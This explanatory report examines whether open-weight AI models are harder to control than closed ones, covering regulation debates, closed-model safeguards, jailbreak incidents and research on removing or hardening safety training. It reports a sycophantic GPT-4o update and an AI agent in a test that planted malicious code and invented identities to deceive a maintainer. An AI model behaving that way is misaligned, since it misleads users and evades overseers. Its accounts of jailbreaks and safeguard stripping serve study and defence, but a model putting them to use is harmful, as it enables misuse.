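# Is open-source AI harder to control than proprietary AI, and can existing product regulation cover its risks?

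## What was claimed, and what do "open", "closed" and "control" mean?

Open-source AI usually means artificial intelligence models, such as Meta's Llama, that their developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter. People use a closed, or proprietary, model through its developer's servers, as with ChatGPT. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing models makes AI more dangerous. They also disagree about whether the law should apply when a developer builds a model or later, through the safety rules that already cover products that contain AI.

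Both disagreements came up in one exchange in Steven Levy's interview with Yann LeCun, which WIRED published in December 2023. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Levy suggested that open-source AI is difficult to control and regulate. LeCun disagreed, saying that product rules already exist where safety matters, and gave drugs as an example. According to TechRadar's summary of the interview, *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he also said that developers build guardrails into their systems. On whether it makes sense to regulate AI research and development, he said, "I don't think it does."

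Levy had raised both regulation and control, and LeCun mainly addressed regulation. A technology is hard to regulate if legislators cannot write workable rules for it, or cannot find anyone to hold to those rules. It is hard to control if nobody can in practice stop a particular use, recall a faulty version or cut off a particular person. Something can easily be regulated without being controlled. For example, tax law regulates cash payments in great detail, but nobody controls where a banknote goes next. The drug example is about regulation. LeCun said less about control, mainly citing the guardrails and making a claim about the hardware an attacker would need.

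### What a developer can publish

A language model is a set of files on a computer. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts three parts: the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation; the parameters, which are mainly the weights; and the inference code, which carries out the calculation. The weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text until the model becomes good at filling in missing words. The weights store whatever the model has learned, including from any later training to refuse dangerous requests.

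Two other components, the training code and the training data, are used to produce the weights. Someone who has the weights and the inference code can run the model without them, but needs both to trace where the model's behavior came from or to rebuild it from scratch.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A company can use it to turn a general-purpose model into a farming adviser, for example. LeCun told the UN Security Council in December 2024 that people had downloaded Llama 650 million times since the middle of 2023 and had published 85,000 models derived from it (*9821st meeting*, 2024).

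Most people who use AI never handle these files. They type into a website or an app, which sends the text to the developer's servers. The model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Businesses can send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). In both cases, known as hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can inspect a request before it reaches the model.

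There are several stopping points between secrecy and full publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, rejects the split into open and closed altogether. It proposes tiers of release, with openness at each step depending on credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. A rough version of the range looks like this:

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example |
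|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | A model that a laboratory runs for its own staff |
| Selected partners | Use of the model, by invitation | Anthropic's Mythos, a model for finding security flaws, as first offered in 2026 |
| Hosted access | Answers, through a website, app or API | ChatGPT |
| Open weights | The weights and the code to run them | Llama, Mixtral, Granite |
| Open source, strictly | The training code and detailed information on the data as well | OLMo, Pythia |

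Companies move between these categories. LeCun recalls in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that Meta's leaders argued every week before deciding to publish Llama 2, and that he favored release. By 2026 Meta had pulled back from open releases, and Chinese laboratories led in open models. OpenAI became more open when it published the GPT-OSS models. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes this as a significant shift for a company that had championed the closed approach.

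In public debate, people tend to treat the last two rows of the table as the same thing. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, an open-source AI system comes with all the necessary code, data and parameters, on legal terms that the organisation approves. InfoQ (2024) explains that a developer need not always release the data themselves, but must describe where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and processed them, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

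Even so, most of the famous "open-source" models do not meet this standard, usually because their developers publish the weights without the full training code or an adequate account of the data. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant, and OLMo and Pythia as compliant. Llama, which LeCun presented to the Security Council as free and open source, is by this standard an open-weight model. The difference matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to audit the training, but much less for control, because the weights and a program to run them are enough to use and retrain the model.

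### Control by whom?

"Control" needs the same care. At least three parties can have it, and one party's gain is often another's loss.

A developer controls its users when it can decide who uses the model and for what. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave OpenAI as an example at a US Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September 2023, where LeCun also testified (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Ding said that offering its model through an API let OpenAI impose rules on how people used it. Researchers could still experiment with ChatGPT, while developers in China could not use it at all. Ding thought this a better balance than open release for specific, powerful models, though he agreed that openness helps a technology to spread.

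Users control a model when they can run it on their own machines, adapt it, and keep using it whatever its maker decides. At a United Nations meeting on open-source AI in June 2026, Sergio Gago, chief technology officer of the software company Cloudera, pointed out that the provider of a hosted model can raise the price, limit the number of requests, retire the model, rewrite the terms of service or withdraw a capability from a whole market. An institution that thought it had bought a technology then discovers, in Gago's words, that it "only rented permission to use it".

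State control is the power to make developers and users comply. That same month, for example, the Trump administration cited national security and told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Maddyness reported. One instruction to one company was enough to reach users in every other country. When a model's weights are published, users don't have to go through a single company's servers, so a government has to find somewhere else to intervene.

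Whether open AI is harder to control depends on who is supposed to control what. LeCun's worry is the opposite of his critics'. He told Levy in 2023 that he did not want a small number of companies on the American West Coast to control the systems through which people will soon interact with the digital world. In 2026 he said that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to selected companies "is nothing more than a form of control". On this view, developers' control over their users is a large part of the danger, and open weights are the remedy.

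### Rules for products and rules for development

Product regulation sets safety rules for a thing that a company sells, or that people use for a stated purpose, and it makes a named company responsible. For example, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses a language model to talk to patients answers to the regulator for the device, wherever the model came from.

Development regulation governs how a developer trains, tests or releases a model, whatever anyone later does with it. California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed law of this kind, would have obliged developers of the most powerful models to meet various safety requirements and report safety incidents (Fortune, 2024). In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, objected to its requirements for safety assessments and a means of shutting models down. His main objection was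 that a developer might be liable if somebody else used its model to cause, for instance, $500 million in damage. LeCun endorsed Ng's case in a July 2024 post, writing that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, a decision Ng celebrated in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

A single law can contain both kinds of rule. Ng (2023) made this point about the European Union's draft AI Act in *Keep Open Source Free!*. He approved of the parts that dealt with particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications or predicts crime, but objected to the reporting duties placed on companies that develop general-purpose models.

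### The argument for regulating uses

LeCun held his view well before ChatGPT existed. In July 2021, soon after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, he told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. He was sceptical of the European proposal, though less scathing than Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who called it a disaster.

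Ng gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. He defines a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific use of it to meet a particular customer's need. An electric motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and blenders and dialysis machines would disappear along with the bombs. An inspector also could not tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng credits the general principle that safety is a property of applications and not of models to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

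Ng's version does not depend on models being easy to control. He grants that there is no known defence against fine-tuning that strips an open model of its safety training. He adds that closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards without changing its weights. He likens a model to a motor and concludes that, because nobody can build a motor incapable of harm, regulators should look at its applications, such as a blender or a bomb.

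In his 2023 Senate testimony, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun accepted that not every model can or should be open. He also invited governments to set common standards where existing regulation leaves gaps, and named transparency requirements, safety mitigations and red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A month later he was sharper, telling the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*). He accused those who wanted such regulation of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield established companies from competitors. In 2024 he told the Security Council that foundation models must go through rigorous testing and that international rules should not hinder the development or deployment of open ones. These statements are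 compatible if the testing is a professional standard, but fit together less easily if a law requires it before release, since that would regulate development.

By 2026 LeCun had left Meta, founded a company called AMI Labs and become an adviser to the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI. He put his case in more political terms in a keynote at UN Open Source Week in New York, which Richardson's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026) dates to 23 June. He argued that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that cultural diversity and democracy will suffer if a handful of companies in the United States and China supply those assistants. He called the dangers of misuse "very, very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. Days earlier, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he had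 summed up his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

In the discussion after the keynote he returned to control, this time in the engineer's sense of whether a model does what its makers intend. He said large language models are "not really controllable", because companies fine-tune them to withhold the recipe for a bioweapon, but somebody can always find a prompt that the designers did not imagine. He was not very alarmed, because he thinks such models almost never reveal anything that a textbook or a library would not. He also expects a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI, to obey guardrails that no prompt can get round. The weakness he described affects language models in general, including those whose weights never leave their developer's servers.

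## What control does a developer keep over a closed model, and how does it fail?

When a developer keeps its model's weights private, every request to the model passes through the developer's servers or those of a cloud company under contract. This gives the developer several controls, from choosing who can use the model to switching it off.

### The controls, from admission to withdrawal

The developer of a closed model can give different users different safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. This control depends on keeping the weights. The developer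 can cancel a login that a partner lends out, but a partner with the weights could pass on the model itself.

A developer can hardly enforce rules about who may use its model if it cannot tell who its users are. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a selfie and a passport or driving licence, to be checked by an outside company, Persona. The policy covers personal accounts but not business or API customers, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. OpenAI may ask ChatGPT users for similar proof, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Both companies can insist because they can refuse service. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer needs no account, so the developer has no chance to ask for identification.

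The developer can filter requests and the model's answers using classifiers, smaller AI systems that block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It prohibits uses such as creating ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. It also blocks penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system with permission, because the same request could come from someone without permission. In a lower-risk group, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find, it allows many requests but still blocks a large share. Ordinary debugging and patching should get through. When a classifier blocks something, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

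A classifier is a separate program that runs beside the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish one too, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, warns businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. Only the refusals trained into the weights are included in every copy, and fine-tuning can remove them.

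Some misuse shows up only across many requests. A single prompt that asks a model to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable. But if variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably harvesting the answers to train another model, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. A developer needs records to find such patterns, so Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it admits hurts it with customers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists other things to monitor, including the hardware, the model's internal computations and the reasoning steps that some models write out before they answer. The developer has access to all of these only when the model runs on its own servers. When it finds misuse, it can ban the account, and the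 banned user has no copy of the model to keep using.

The developer can also repair the model or withdraw it. Because all users depend on the developer's copies, a change to those copies reaches everyone. OpenAI needed this control in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update. It now suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

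The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything.

That August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It wrote in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to be sycophantic, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Most would probably have done so, since few people want a faulty model. But a recall matters most when some users prefer the fault, and those users could have kept the old files. OpenAI therefore had to look for the worst case before releasing the model. It fine-tuned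 the model as an attacker might, and concluded that even then the model stayed below the company's threshold for high biological, chemical or cyber risk.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In the weeks before, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

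On launch day, Xander Davies, head of the red team at AISI, the British government's testing body, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, his team had got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to use software tools to carry out several malicious steps (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

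The government acted because Amazon reported that its researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

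Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could have kept using the models, but the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched off both models for everyone. The company could cut off hundreds of millions of people that evening, but could not limit the shutdown to those the directive covered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded, in its note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that developers now need to consider internal controls on users' nationality.

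Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It also tested other models to see how unusual Fable 5's behaviour had been. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. By its account, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but that does not settle how much help the jailbreak gave.

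Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or if circumstances changed.

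No such order could have recalled Kimi K2.7. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights of a model called Kimi K2.7 Code, presumably the one Anthropic tested, under a modified version of the permissive MIT software licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2.7 Code*). By coincidence, they came out on 12 June, the day of the directive, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026). Others then made copies. One of these, Unsloth's *Kimi-K2.7-Code-GGUF*, which was converted for common software that runs models locally, shows 271,883 downloads in a single month. The US government could have told American companies to stop hosting the model, but it could not have deleted the files that people already held.

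If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did little to keep the ability Amazon demonstrated away from attackers. Officials may still have had a reason to act if they feared that the same technique would give access to abilities that only Fable 5 had, though Anthropic says it did not. The advantage of the best closed models over open ones can also be brief. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, records that Moonshot released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3, on 27 July, less than four weeks after Fable 5 returned. Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, though such benchmarks are a poor guide to hacking ability.

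### How the controls fail

Jailbreaks are the most familiar failure, and no developer has eliminated them. AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested for a 2025 report, though protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks was falling in figures developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, and relies on making them hard to produce and noticing them quickly.

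Jailbreaks vary in severity, so counting them does not measure the danger they pose. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. For example, it would have been serious if a jailbroken model had discovered the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, but a model that finds it today adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it. On this reasoning, the harm from a jailbreak in a closed model depends partly on what people can already do with open ones. In June 2026 governments had no agreed standard of this kind to apply.

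Fine-tuning services also let outsiders influence a closed model's weights without receiving them. Some developers let customers upload training examples, then train a private copy of the model on them and host it. Bengio and colleagues describe studies in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A developer who screens uploads for content such as weapons recipes could therefore approve examples that damage the model's behaviour far beyond their topic. The developer can still test the finished copy before anyone uses it, monitor it like any other hosted model and delete it.

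Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, is harder to undo. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million of the exchanges from MiniMax and over 3.4 million from Moonshot. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

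Anthropic is making these allegations against competitors, though it says it matched technical data from the requests to the laboratories and, in Moonshot's case, to the public profiles of senior staff. Distillation does not copy the weights, and the new model may be worse than the original. But it may also lack the original's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot patch or withdraw it. Moonshot also publishes the Kimi models, so some of what it learned from a closed model may now be available to anyone with enough hardware.

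Theft of the weights would be worse still, because the thief would have the model without the classifiers or logs, and the developer would have no account to ban. Developers include protection of the weights in their published safety frameworks. However, Bengio and colleagues cite research on AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that the companies performed worst on securing model weights.

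Unauthorised use is a lesser breach than theft. In April 2026 a few members of a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them was an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they still had access when Bloomberg published the story, but had not used it for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable once Anthropic had given access to some 40 companies, where thousands of people could probably use the model. He also inferred that China must already have broken in, but offered no evidence. The group used the model through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it discovered them.

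Controls also fail when they stop the wrong people. Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. But the burden falls unevenly, because penetration testers routinely work with software exploits that most people never ask about. Biologists have a similar problem. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to the older model.

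Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests to create what it calls a safety margin. Because the classifier also refuses requests that are probably innocent, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it tends to reach only innocent material. The company says it expects to block professional security work until it can better restrict such work to people it trusts. Stronger identity checks might therefore allow looser filters, but users would have to give up some privacy.

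### Who checks the developer?

A developer has real but imperfect control over a closed model. After most of these failures, it can still retrain the classifier, close the account or restore an earlier model. It loses this control only over stolen weights and, to a lesser degree, distilled copies, which have left its servers. But the developer has to notice the problem and choose to act, and it has a financial reason not to, because withdrawing a product loses it money. OpenAI launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease because users in its trial liked it.

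Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models, and found that many of the measures in them are voluntary. Governments can intervene more forcefully. In June 2026, all users of an Anthropic product lost access to it because of a letter from the US government, but the letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

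Outside testers depend largely on the companies' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested earlier models and its findings had led Anthropic to change its defences. Weeks before, AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the test did not represent ordinary use. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that a later review can still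 find problems, but too late for the developer to fix its safeguards before launch. Neither side has disclosed whether British researchers will get access to Mythos 5.1.

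## Can safeguards last once a model's weights are public?

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters around it, so researchers have looked for safeguards built into the model itself that survive attempts to remove them. They have made some kinds of dangerous knowledge much harder to restore, but nobody has made restoring it impossible.

### Why safeguards come off

Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published optional filters to go with their open-weight models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, these filters help prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated users and give businesses something to build on. A hospital that wants a safe chatbot has no reason to remove them.

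The refusals trained into the weights are harder to avoid, but they are shallow because of the order in which a model learns. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during this stage. Safety training comes later and is much shorter. It teaches the model to recognise and decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have learned the chemistry.

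O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that calls such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training can remove the wrapper with far less effort than teaching the abilities would take. Some edits to the weights suppress refusals without further training.

### How common tampered models are

Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, that people had deliberately altered to remove their safeguards. Casper (2025) explained in a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that he had searched the site for two words people use to advertise such models. The count misses altered models without those labels and may include many versions of the same original. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000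 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tried removing the safeguards from open models. The Financial Times used a free program to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its story republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The program's developer said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Google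 replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own rigorously before release.

The newspaper showed that the models would answer, but not that the answers were correct or hard to find elsewhere. Download figures are also weak evidence of how people use a model, since someone might want an unrestricted one to write crime fiction. The harm is much clearer for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

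*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested tampering more systematically by applying nine kinds of it to each of 21 open-weight models. Most simulated a malicious user, but two simulated a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 versions and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because tampering can make a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to be useful. Without the limit, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

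The researchers scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the model complied and its answer was more specific and convincing. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company could accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

All 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which announced the results in August 2026, calls them leading models. Five were versions of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. In shorter tests, the team found models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters just as easy to alter. As in the newspaper's test, a high score does not mean that the instructions would work.

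### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with text related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed the relevant documents from the training data of some of them.

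Their filter has two stages. The first lets a document through unless it contains at least two words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed. In the second stage, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples separates ordinary biology from the material to remove. This stage used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. For the main part of the training data, however, the team used only the blocklist and removed everything it caught, which was 8.42% of the documents, many of them harmless.

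The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) of this training, on about 300 million tokens. That was over ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which a model that merely refuses already knows.

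The filter did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them. When the researchers provided a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could find it as well as the unfiltered one could. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the information without the model, so the added danger may be limited. They also tried combining the filter with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. The combination stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but neither it nor any other defence they tested held when the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

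Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to help with virology, which it can learn only from a small set of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a bad request.

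By contrast, OpenAI's researchers applied a form of filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Filtering out an entire scientific field seems to work better than filtering out a narrow topic, because a model can often infer a narrow topic from related material. But developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can hardly tell why one filter works and another fails.

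It is also unclear what a developer should remove from the training data when the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. A model trained without any material on software exploits would be bad at hacking, but also at giving security advice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that filtering such dual-use knowledge is hard to get right, but is still the safer option while defences added later are so weak. It suggests that a developer could train the missing material back into a separate version of the model at reasonable cost, although this would be expensive for an attacker.

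*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the effect was larger in larger models. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also repeatedly adjusted the weights throughout pretraining to make the model worse at the unwanted subject. To match an unfiltered model on that subject, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. However, they used general medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the model had only a billion parameters.

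### Hardening a finished model

A developer has to choose which data to filter out before training a model. If tests later reveal a dangerous ability that the filter missed, the developer might have to retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model, so many researchers would prefer a defence that works on a finished model.

One such defence is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates the fine-tuning that an attacker might do, then adjusts the weights so that the same attack achieves less. Published results often show models withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when other researchers test the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose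 one outside that range.

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Their 21 models included five with defences, and only the one trained with a method called TAR had a noticeably lower worst score, by 0.12. But TAR had also cut that model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After some tuning, one reduced a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same model scored at least 0.82 when the attack was at full strength. Such a defence might still protect against careless fine-tuning or an attacker who makes little effort.

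Unlearning is meant to delete particular knowledge or skills from a finished model, which would give the benefits of filtering without retraining. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports, based on the most comprehensive set of attacks on unlearning methods, that they mostly obscure the knowledge instead of removing it.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) reports two cases in which training suppressed a model's answers but the model could still pick out the correct ones. The two researchers, from the AI company Reflection, used harmless targets such as capital cities and the programming language Perl. They trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. They then asked it to judge answers suggested by a small model, one at a time, with a yes or no. When the right answer was among them, the trained model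 picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% before the training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small model did about as well on its own. A standard unlearning method made models much worse at completing sentences about the facts, but they still recognised the right answer every time.

The results for Perl were worse for defenders. When Proud and Fram edited a small part of the model, they could remove much of its ability to write Perl without harming its other skills, but training on eight examples restored at least half of what it had lost. When they edited more of the model, its Perl ability tended to collapse suddenly, and often the model also got worse at related languages or produced broken output. In a separate experiment, they made a model's refusals resistant to one kind of attack, but fine-tuning, a different attack, had overcome the refusals by the first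 check, after eight steps. They conclude that developers cannot currently rely on unlearning alone to justify releasing a model. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the methods might behave differently on the most capable models.

### Testing, staged release and tracing

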